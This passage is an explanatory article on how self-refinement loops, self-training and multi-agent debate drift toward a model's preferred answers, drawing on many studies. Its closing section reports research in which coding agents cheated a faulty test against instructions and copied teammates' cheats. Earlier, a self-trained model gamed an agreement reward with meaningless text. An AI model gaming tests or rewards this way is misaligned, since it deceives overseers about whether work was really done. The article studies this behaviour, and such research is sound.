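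To measure this, the researchers counted the edits needed to turn each version into the one two rounds earlier and divided by the text's length. They subtracted the average from 1, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, but neighboring versions differed more than versions two rounds apart.

The instruction to reword probably explains much of the pattern. A model that has to reword a text can't repeat it, so the most probable alternative is often the version before it. When Wang and colleagues also showed the models that previous version and asked for something different from both, the models cycled through three versions. Polishing a text, the task closest to refinement, scored 0.86 for two-step repetition. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round barely weakened the cycle,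 and alternating between four models did not break it.

The selection method also encouraged cycles. In each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycles, as expected if the cycles depend partly on always keeping the most probable candidate.

A cycle breaks one of the theorem's conditions. A chain that alternates between texts A and B still has a stationary distribution, with half the probability on each, and over a long run it spends half its time at each. But the chance of finding it at A never approaches one half, because a chain that starts at A is always at A after an even number of rounds. A different starting text may also lead to a different pair, in which case the chain's long-run behavior depends on where it started.

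Bayesian learners who sample their answers can't produce this alternation for any prior. Once the museum chain has settled, 80% of people believe Monday, so two people picked independently would both believe it 64% of the time. Neighbors in the chain both believe it about 73% of the time, because each learns from the one before. In general, the chance that two neighbors share hypothesis h is:

the sum, over all d, of P(d) × P(h|d)²

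This probability is at least P(h)², the chance for two independent people, because the average of a set of squares is at least the square of their average. Neighboring Bayesian learners therefore agree at least as often as chance, whereas in a two-step cycle each version differs from the one before it and resembles the one two rounds earlier.

However, the hypothesis in a paraphrasing chain could be the text's meaning rather than its wording. A model might keep the meaning fixed while the wording alternates, and Wang and colleagues found that models with stronger cycles tended to preserve meaning better. The cycles are therefore good evidence that wording does not follow the theorem, but much weaker evidence about what happens to the facts.

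### Chains of learners that don't follow Bayes' rule

A defender of the drift argument can reply that it doesn't need Bayesian learners, because any small, consistent bias can build up along a chain. Suppose, for example, that people in the museum chain have no expectations about closing days and just repeat what they hear, but they mishear "Tuesday" as "Monday" 4% of the time and "Monday" as "Tuesday" 1% of the time. In the long run, 80% of them say "Monday" (0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01)), the same share as in the Bayesian chain.

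The reply supports the claim that the chain drifts, but not the claim that it drifts toward a prior. The 80% in this chain comes from the ratio of the two mishearing rates and doesn't match anyone's prior belief. If the error rates were 2% and 3%, the chain would end at 40% "Monday", even in a city where nearly every museum closes on Mondays.

Research on human learners also suggests that a single step may not predict where a chain ends. In *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2019) studied how people learn an artificial language in which some usage varies. People often regularize such a language, producing less variation than they heard. The researchers found two separate causes, the load on people's memory and attention and the fact that the material was linguistic. When they simulated passing the language down through generations, conditions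 with similar effects on one learner led to different outcomes, and the resulting languages did not simply mirror the learners' biases.

The study supports the reply only in part, because it concerns how biases build up and doesn't show that the learners broke Bayes' rule. It suggests that two models could change a draft by similar amounts in one refinement round and still produce different drafts after repeated rounds.

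### Priors or attractors

Perez and colleagues avoid the problem by speaking of attractors instead of priors. A system can have an attractor without having beliefs, as a pendulum does when it comes to rest at the bottom of its swing. The term also suits the properties they measured, such as text length, which is easy to track through a chain but isn't a hypothesis that a reader infers from evidence.

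They are right that convergence alone doesn't show that a chain has a prior. The mishearing example has an attractor but no prior, and an observer who saw only the final answers couldn't distinguish it from the Bayesian chain.

But a prior predicts more than an attractor does. An attractor fitted to rephrasing chains predicts how other rephrasing chains will end, and little else. A prior should also predict the model's answers to new questions, and it should have less influence when the evidence is strong. GPT-4's judgements of cause and effect modestly supported the first prediction, and the planted bias in the light puzzle supported the second. The word "prior" is useful where such predictions succeed, even if the model follows Bayes' rule only roughly.

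Researchers can often study whether a loop loses right answers without using the word "prior". Using the improvement and degradation probabilities requires no assumption about what happens inside the model, so the convergence that Yang and colleagues measured in Llama 3 8B would stand even if the model turned out to have no prior.

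## When the model's preferred answer is also the true one

When a self-refinement loop settles on the model's preferred answer, the result is wrong only if that answer is wrong. In the museum example, the pull toward Monday misled people about a museum that closed on Tuesdays, but for most museums it would correct a mistaken report of "Tuesday".

### What a majority vote does to right and wrong preferences

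Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. Someone asks it 11 times, independently, and takes the more common answer. The vote is right if at least six of the 11 samples are right:

P(vote right) = the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k)

If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 independent samples is right about 75% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 25% of the time. With 101 samples, these figures become about 98% and 2%.

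The effect on a whole test depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on 70 of 100 questions and a 40% chance on the other 30. Single answers then score 54% on average, an 11-sample vote scores 60%, and a very large vote approaches 70%. If the proportions are reversed, single answers score 46%, an 11-sample vote scores 40%, and a very large vote approaches 30%.

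A loop that only reproduced the model's default distribution of answers would leave the two kinds of question at 60% and 40%. Voting widens that gap, much as learners who always pick the likeliest hypothesis can turn a weak preference into a strong one.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) built a theory of self-improvement on this effect. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model's probability toward the responses that the model itself scores highest. Their main score is the log-probability of the whole response, but they also tested log-probability divided by length and majority voting on the final answer. A model's judgment of its own response would also fit the definition, but they did not test it.

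Sharpening adds no new information about the question, because the model produces both the responses and the scores. Huang and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a model can't create information by training on its own output. Sharpening can still help because a model's best response may be hard to find. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can require an impractical search.

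Suppose a model starts its response with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time. Three continuations are equally likely after "The", and only one is possible after "A". Choosing the most likely word at each step produces a response that starts with "The" and has a probability of 20%, even though the response that starts with "A" has a probability of 40%. Drawing several responses and comparing their probabilities would probably find the one that starts with "A".

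One version of sharpening uses reinforcement learning, with a setting β that limits how far the model can move from its original form. In the ideal case:

new probability of a response ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

If two responses start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, setting β to 1/3 raises each probability to the fourth power, and the first response ends up with 84% after the two are rescaled to sum to 100%. If the first response is wrong, the right one falls from 40% to 16%.

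The paper's main guarantee covers a simpler method: draw many responses to each prompt, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune the model on the responses kept. With enough prompts and samples, the new model puts nearly all its probability on the original model's most probable response, for nearly all prompts. This requires a model flexible enough to represent the distribution of the selected responses. The number of samples also grows with a quantity called the coverage coefficient:

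C = the average, over prompts, of 1 ÷ (probability of the most probable response)

If that probability is 1% for every prompt, C is 100. A hundred draws would then include the most probable response 63% of the time, and 300 draws 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and read their probabilities needs more samples as C grows. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid this growth, but the guarantee requires the best response to beat the runner-up by a clear margin, along with other assumptions about the model.

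None of these theorems implies that the most probable response is correct. In the experiments, which tested seven models on mathematics, logic and science questions, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat a single random response for every combination of model and task. The gains over choosing the most likely word at each step were less consistent, although every model improved on at least one task.

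More samples sometimes made the results worse. Llama 3.2 3B was too weak on some tasks for its probabilities to be a useful guide. On grade-school mathematics, the method led GPT-3.5 to favor short responses. These have higher probabilities because they contain fewer words, but they leave out the reasoning that the model needed.

### When agreement becomes the reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, examined what happens when this kind of training continues for a long time. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. With no answer key, the training gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the majority answer to that problem and 0 otherwise.

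At first, rewarding agreement worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. The model's accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at roughly double its level before training. With two of the three training sets, that peak matched the result of training with an answer key.

The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 problems, many of them difficult. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model began writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because all 32 of its answers to a problem agreed.

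The majority answer changed as the model trained. Early on, it reflected what the original model could work out about each problem. Later, the model's answers stopped depending on the problem, which made it easier for them to agree. This is the worst kind of drift described at the start.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to identify the peak. This brings in a little outside information.
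- **Fixing the target.** The researchers took majority answers from the original model once and trained toward those. Training stayed stable and accuracy was about as good, which suggests that most of the gain came from answers the original model already favored.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the third of the problems with the largest majorities avoided the collapse over three passes through the data. Accuracy was comparable to training on the full set with an answer key.

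The last method needs no answer key, and it fits the voting example if large majorities are right more often than narrow ones. An ordinary refinement loop can't collapse this way because it doesn't change the model.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

Models often prefer an answer because it resembles text that was common in their training data. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that this would affect even mechanical tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. For decoding a simple cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%. In one example, GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30, a number that appears much more often in text.

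The input fully determines the answer to such tasks, so every other answer has a likelihood of zero and, under Bayes' rule, the prior should have no influence. The prior can matter only if the model works out the answer unreliably, because an answer with a higher prior probability can then replace the correct one. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same pattern in OpenAI's o1, a newer model than GPT-4, although o1 made far fewer errors on many of the tasks.

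More recent tests alter famous puzzles so that the well-known answer no longer applies. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday and there is no trick.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
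|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version, so the preference that helped on the originals hurt on the altered riddles.

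The models might have made fewer errors with extended reasoning, which none of them used. Many altered riddles still asked how the situation was possible, which encourages readers to look for a trick, though the human participants read the same words. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% across both versions, so a model can do well on the originals without doing badly on the altered ones.

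*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) found a similar weakness in probability. Sixteen model configurations averaged 96% on textbook exercises but 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. Accuracy fell by more than 20% when classic paradoxes were disguised but kept their mathematical structure.

One problem changed the Monty Hall puzzle so that the player should stay instead of switching. In the classic version, a player picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep, and switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the player wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell apart from the other. The host randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the other sheep.

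If the player's door hides the wanted sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep. If it hides the car, the host had only a 50% chance of revealing the ordinary sheep. So the wanted sheep is twice as likely as the car to be behind the player's door, and staying wins two times out of three. Several models gave the classic answer, "switch".

Explicit reasoning generally helped with the counterintuitive problems, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest, at 84%. But when the prompt included a wrong argument that one of the models had written earlier, scores fell by an average of 34%, compared with 11% for a wrong answer without an argument. The prompt presented these as the user's opinion, so a model's own draft might affect its answers less. Still, a refinement loop whose first draft is wrong also gives the model a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

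### Knowledge that the question fails to bring out

Another test asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to get a car cleaned. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking. The study measured each preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by that of "drive". Log-odds are convenient because Bayes' rule turns into addition:

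log-odds after evidence = log-odds before + weight of the evidence

The need to bring the car should rule out walking at any distance, but it only lowered the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. For example, if a short distance contributes +8 and the need for the car contributes −5, the total is +3, which is a 95% preference for walking. A longer distance could make the total negative, and the model would then correctly choose driving, but only because the distance was longer.

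Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, assembled 1,145 tasks with similar traps. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided 54.8% of them. The researchers selected tasks that a strong model had failed, so this figure doesn't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use. They also found that models could often supply the missing fact once the misleading task was gone, and that simple changes to the prompt prevented many of the errors.

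These results suggest that the wording of a critique matters. Asking the model again whether to walk or drive would probably produce the same preference, but asking whether the plan would get the car washed could bring out knowledge the model didn't use in its first answer, without any outside information.

A more capable model won't necessarily use such knowledge. *MedEinst* (2026) altered medical cases so that a familiar diagnosis became wrong, and found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and its resistance to the trap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than weaker models on the ordinary cases, but its trap rate of 60.9% was significantly higher than theirs.

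The newest models do better on trick questions in general. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a set of more than 200 such questions and everyday reasoning problems, and lists Claude Fable at 81.9% and people at 83.7%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, lists newer scores from September 8 of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

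The leading models now score about as well as the human baseline on SimpleBench. That baseline comes from only nine people, so a three-point gap means little. The models still miss about one question in seven. SimpleBench doesn't pair its questions with familiar originals, so we can't tell from these scores how many of the errors come from models giving a familiar answer.

### When the best solution runs against people's expectations

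The arrowhead experiment in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* shows how the match between expectations and the truth affects a chain that also receives feedback. To measure people's expectations, Thompson and Griffiths first had 250 people, in 25 chains of ten, look at a virtual arrowhead for three seconds and redraw it from memory. They used the average design as an estimate of the prior.

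Another 1,000 people, arranged in chains, tried to improve arrowhead designs. Each person redrew the previous person's design from memory, tested four variations, saw their scores, and submitted a final design. There were four environments with 25 chains each, and the environments differed only in which arrowhead scored the maximum of 1,000 points.

| Gap between best and expected width (pixels) | Gap between best and expected length (pixels) | Average score |
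|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 950 |
| 28 | 8 | 934 |
| 12 | 33 | 883 |
| 28 | 33 | 856 |

Scores were lowest where the best design was furthest from people's expectations. They did not improve significantly after the third generation, so the chains had settled short of the best design. Simulated chains of searchers without expectations approached the best design in every environment.

Thompson and Griffiths explain the result as a balance between two forces. In each generation, testing closes a share g of the gap to the best design, and memory closes a share b of the gap to the expected one. The chain settles where the two balance:

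long-run design = expected design + (g ÷ (g + b)) × (best design − expected design)

If testing closes 10% of the gap to the best design and memory closes 20% of the gap to the expected one, the chain stops a third of the way from the expected design to the best. In the experiment, the fraction was 0.33 for width and 0.34 for length, so memory pulled about twice as strongly as testing.

People who could get feedback by testing their designs still did better in all four environments than those who only redrew them. In the least favorable environment, redrawing alone produced designs that scored no better than random ones.

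In the formula, the chain reaches the best design if b is zero, even when g is small. The participants had to rebuild each arrowhead from memory, so their expectations could bias the design again in every generation. A language model has the whole draft in its context, so its b would come mainly from rewriting. If a loop receives useful feedback, revising only the parts criticized in that feedback should therefore bring it closer to the best answer than rewriting the whole draft.

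## When several models pass work to one another

The people in the arrowhead experiment had similar expectations, so every generation shifted the designs in the same direction. A refinement loop could instead pass its draft between models with different priors, whose biases might cancel out. Sometimes they do, but the final output can also end up close to the priors of whichever model's revisions depend least on the draft it receives.

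### Chains of different learners

Navarro and colleagues simulated people learning an artificial language in which a grammatical rule applied to only some sentences. Each learner saw ten sentences and produced ten more for the next learner. Some learners weakly expected the rule to apply to about 67% of sentences, while others strongly expected it to apply to only about 9%.

Chains with only one kind of learner settled at that kind's expectation, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts. Chains split evenly between the two kinds settled at 27%, well below the 38% average of the two expectations. Learners with the weak expectation moved from 67% to 36%, while those with the strong one moved only from 9% to 17.5%.

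A small minority can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference and 5% were almost sure that the rule always applied. The rule ended up in nearly 80% of sentences. When learners picked the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling one, almost all of them adopted the rule.

The two-state model of right and wrong drafts shows why. Suppose that in each round a loop picks model A or model B at random to revise the draft. With i for a model's improvement probability and d for its degradation probability, the long-run accuracy is:

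L = (i(A) + i(B)) ÷ (i(A) + i(B) + d(A) + d(B))

The mixed loop's limit is an average of the limits the two models would reach alone, weighted by each model's i + d. A model that largely ignores the draft and writes its own answer has a high i + d, so it has more influence. If A repairs 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 10% of right ones, while B repairs 2% and spoils 6%, A alone would settle at 75%, B alone at 25%, and the mixed loop at 67%. If A instead repaired 3% and spoiled 1%, while B repaired 10% and spoiled 30%, their separate limits would be the same, but the mixed loop would settle at 30%.

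Navarro and colleagues also simulated populations in which every learner had a different bias. The average belief moved substantially under only one of six sets of assumptions, in which the most extreme learners were also the most confident and all leaned the same way. If models have equally strong, opposite biases, those biases could therefore cancel out in the average.

### A mixed chain of people

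Navarro and colleagues tested the idea on people by asking who would be Australia's prime minister after the 2016 election. The options were the two main party leaders, Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, and two retired politicians, John Howard and Britain's Gordon Brown. Each of 320 people, either American online workers or students in Sydney, first read a randomly chosen recommendation from an imaginary friend who knew Australian politics but had been drinking.

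About 60% of the Americans followed the advice, while 58% of the Australians' answers were "Turnbull", whatever the friend recommended. The researchers then built chains from these responses by treating each answer as the advice for the next person. Brown was the most common answer in all-American chains, but Turnbull became the most common once 10% to 20% of the chain was Australian.

Turnbull won the election, so mixing brought the Americans closer to the truth. This worked because the people who ignored the advice also knew the subject, but people who are stubborn and wrong have just as much influence in a chain.

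The all-American chains also didn't match a separately measured prior. Other Americans, when asked for probabilities, gave Brown 23%, but 42% of the answers in the chains were Brown. The Americans in the chains may have differed from one another, or they may have picked the answer they thought most likely instead of sampling.

### Learning from several people at once

In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) kept the learners identical but let each one hear several members of the previous generation. The learners chose between two languages, and 95% of utterances fitted the speaker's language. Each learner gave the first language a prior probability of 60% and sampled a language from its posterior.

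When each learner heard one speaker, 60% of the population ended up using the first language. When each heard three utterances from different speakers, 98% did, even with a prior of only 51%. With the 60% prior, the second language took over instead if fewer than about 45% of people used the first at the start.

The learners exaggerated majorities because they assumed that everything they heard came from one language. Suppose two utterances fit the first language and one fits the second. The conflicting pair cancels out, leaving one utterance that is 19 times as likely under the first language (0.95 ÷ 0.05). It multiplies the odds by 19, although the speakers split only two to one. Smith notes that learners who allowed for speakers with different languages might behave differently.

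A model that reads several drafts could make the same mistake by treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than it is. The group would then settle on whichever answer was common at the start, even if the models' shared prior favored a different one.

### Debate and the martingale

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and revises its own, for one or more rounds. A majority vote usually decides the final answer.

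*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes each agent's belief as a tally of marks for each possible answer. An agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the marks. After each round, it adds one mark for every answer it has read, including its own. Suppose an agent has S marks, a share p of them for the right answer, and reads n answers.

1. Before the round, the right answer has p × S marks.
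2. If all the agents have the same belief, each gives the right answer with probability p, so on average n × p of the answers are right.
3. The expected new share is (p × S + n × p) ÷ (S + n), which equals p.

The agent's belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale, meaning that debate does not change it on average. Suppose five agents each start with 6 of 10 marks on the right answer, then add one mark for each of the five answers given. If all five answer correctly, their belief rises to 11 ÷ 15, or 73%. If only one does, it falls to 7 ÷ 15, or 47%. Over many debates, their average belief stays at 60%.

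Voting raises accuracy in this example. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time, whether they vote immediately or debate for one round first.

The proof also covers a single agent that keeps rereading its own answers, which Choi and colleagues describe as iterative self-refinement. On average, such an agent stays at its default answer distribution, the same result that the conditional version of Griffiths and Kalish's theorem gives for a long loop. But early answers keep their influence, unlike in the theorem's chain, because every answer stays in the tally. A few early answers that are right or wrong by chance can therefore shape a whole run.

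### Voting against debating

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. The debates in this table also ended with a vote.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

With Qwen, debate trailed voting after two rounds because of the arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods averaged almost exactly the same. With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the sets, the methods never differed by more than two points.

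The martingale result predicts that the agents' average accuracy, before any vote, should stay flat from round to round. It stayed roughly flat on most of the datasets, but Qwen's average on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% between the first and fifth rounds. The recorded rounds also seem to begin after the agents had already read one another's answers. A single Qwen agent solved 81% of the arithmetic problems, while the five agents averaged 54% in the first recorded round. The first exchange apparently lowered accuracy, contrary to the prediction.

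These experiments give good evidence that plain debate adds little to voting in models of this kind, and weaker evidence that the tally model describes what happens inside a debate.

### What tips a debate toward or away from the truth

Debate can clearly improve results when an answer key is available. When Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. As in the early reports of self-correction, no right answer could be lost. The researchers also tried replacing the key with the majority. When agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, the average reached 76%, slightly below a vote without debate.

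Differences in confidence can also shift the average belief, in either direction. Suppose one agent has 16 of 20 marks on the right answer and another has 1 of 5, so their beliefs average 50%. On average, each agent reads one right answer and one wrong one. The first agent's belief falls from 80% to 77%, and the second's rises from 20% to 29%, which raises the average to 53%. The less certain agent moves further because it has fewer marks. If the more certain agent were the one leaning toward the wrong answer, the average would fall to 47%.

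Confidence therefore helps only when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. They rewarded high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones, and trained the agents to take one another's scores into account.

They also changed how a debate starts by sampling a larger pool of answers and choosing a subset with as many different answers as possible, rather than using the first few. If a model is right 10% of the time, five samples include a right answer 41% of the time, and twenty include one 88% of the time. Across six sets of reasoning questions, their methods beat both ordinary debate and voting.

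However, selecting for diversity can turn a correct majority into a minority. If seven of ten sampled answers are right and the other three are all different, the most diverse group of four contains one right answer and three wrong ones. A vote among the original ten would have succeeded, but after the selection the agents have to recognize the right answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that diverse starting answers help, but the proof assumes that debates with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed.

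Another approach is to train agents to criticize what they read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, had a model write several solutions to a problem, showed it two of them, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer on a second attempt. They report that this improved the model's performance both in debates and on its own.

They also extended the tally model. After reading the other answers, each agent adds some marks based on its own critique. Its expected belief in the right answer becomes:

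new belief = old belief + δ ÷ (S + C)

S is the number of marks before the round, and C is the number added during it. δ measures how many more marks the critique adds to the right answer than it would if it only repeated the agent's old belief. The agent's belief is a martingale again when δ is zero, and the critique moves it away from the truth when δ is negative.

Even a useful critique has less effect with each round. With S = 10, C = 10 and a constant δ of 1, belief rises by 5 points in the first round, 3.3 in the second and 2.5 in the third, because new marks are added to a larger tally each time.

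Debate can also strengthen a shared bias. *On Bias Amplification and Resistance in Multi-Agent Based LLM-as-Judge* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that evaluate other models' answers and found that debate sharply amplified the four biases it tested, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to follow the majority.

### A theorem under which debate wins

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu et al., 2025) proves that debate can beat voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim et al., 2026) compares this theorem with the martingale result and attributes their conflict to different assumptions.

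The tally model counts every answer equally, however good the reasons for it. In the rival model, agents use each full response as evidence about an underlying concept, such as the correct way to understand the question. The theorem assumes that at least one agent's first response fits the true concept better than any other concept, and that responses are independent once the concept is fixed. Each agent can then use Bayes' rule to combine the responses, and a single strong response can outweigh several weak ones.

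Suppose four agents answer that Nigeria's capital is Lagos without giving a reason, and a fifth answers "Abuja" and explains that the capital moved there in 1991. Lagos wins a vote four to one. But suppose each unexplained "Lagos" is three times as likely to appear if Lagos is the capital, and the fifth response is 1,000 times as likely to appear if Abuja is. If both cities were equally likely at the start, the first four responses favor Lagos by 81 to 1, but all five together favor Abuja by about 12 to 1.

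So the theorems make different assumptions about whether an agent can tell a right answer from a wrong one when it reads them. A lone model needs the same ability to check its own draft. If the agents have it, debate can spread a correct minority answer that a vote would discard. Otherwise, they can only count how many agents gave each answer.

The independence assumption also matters. Suppose the fifth response is only 50 times as likely if Abuja is the capital, and the other four agents all repeat one misconception from their training. Their answers then amount to a single piece of evidence favoring Lagos by 3 to 1, so Abuja should win by about 17 to 1. Agents that treat the four answers as independent would calculate odds of 81 to 50 for Lagos.

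Yoa and colleagues conclude that debate is worthwhile only in some cases. In their system, one model answers alone and consults another only when its word probabilities suggest low confidence. They report accuracy comparable to that of a full debate, using close to the same amount of computation as a single agent.

### How much models share their errors

Using different models should help most when they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues express the loss from shared mistakes as an effective number of voters:

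effective voters = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ measures how strongly their answers are correlated, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents count as about 1.7 independent voters, and a hundred count as only about two. Debate tends to raise the correlation because every agent reads the same answers.

*Minority Sentinel* (Chuan He, 2026) argues that current models make strongly correlated errors because they learn from similar text. In debates among three different models on six sets of questions, the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases where the models disagreed. A small program was trained on records of the debates to decide when to overturn the majority, and 81% of the answers it changed were corrected. A language model doing the same job made the overall results worse.

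The one-in-four figure could arise without shared errors. If three independent models are each right 75% of the time on questions with two options, they split with two right and one wrong 42% of the time, and with one right and two wrong 14% of the time. The minority is therefore right in a quarter of the splits. A better test would count the questions on which all three are wrong. Independent models would all be wrong only 1.6% of the time, so a much higher rate would point to shared errors, or to some questions being harder for all three models.

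Panels of models that judge answers provide some more direct evidence. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites work by Kohli in which such panels had far fewer effective votes than members because the judges' errors were correlated. The paper also reports that a single round of debate erases the disagreement that a later check needs. A split vote is a sign that an answer may be wrong, so debating first can remove this warning without making the group more accurate.

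Mixing models can still improve a chain when one member is better than the rest, as it partly did in the translation experiments. But models from different developers do not necessarily make independent errors.

### Copies in conversation

If shared tendencies matter, they should be most visible when copies of the same model talk to each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described open-ended conversations of this kind that drifted toward the same philosophical and spiritual themes. The copies had the same tendencies, so neither counteracted the drift.

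This result fits the finding that looser instructions produce stronger attractors. The result is less informative about refinement, because an open-ended conversation has no question to answer and no source to preserve. As with other attractors, similar themes alone don't show that outputs are moving toward a prior.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pass on behavior that they rarely produce alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong result, so correct code always failed it. Agents could report the problem, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

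When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat that the record attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 still copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. A bad draft can therefore override a model's usual behavior even in a loop with only one model.

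Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. When a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had labeled the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

How often agents cheated also depended on what was passed on to them. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

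These results are compatible with the idea that a chain returns to the model's default, because the theorem allows strong evidence to outweigh a prior in any one step. In this study, the record contained both a working method and a sign that the system had accepted it. The agents could also exploit the faulty test, which rewarded cheating. The study is better evidence that models copy what they see succeed than that they drift without outside influence.

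A rough projection from the two main rates assumes that each agent sees only the previous agent's work, and cheats 94% of the time after a cheat and 4% of the time after honest work. The cheating rate would then settle at 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.06), or 40%, whether or not the first agent cheated, compared with 7% for agents working alone.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If each step in the projected chain had an even chance of going to Claude, the long-run cheating rate would fall from 40% to about 4%. Claude would have most of the influence because it ignored the cheats it received, just as the Australians ignored bad advice about their own election.
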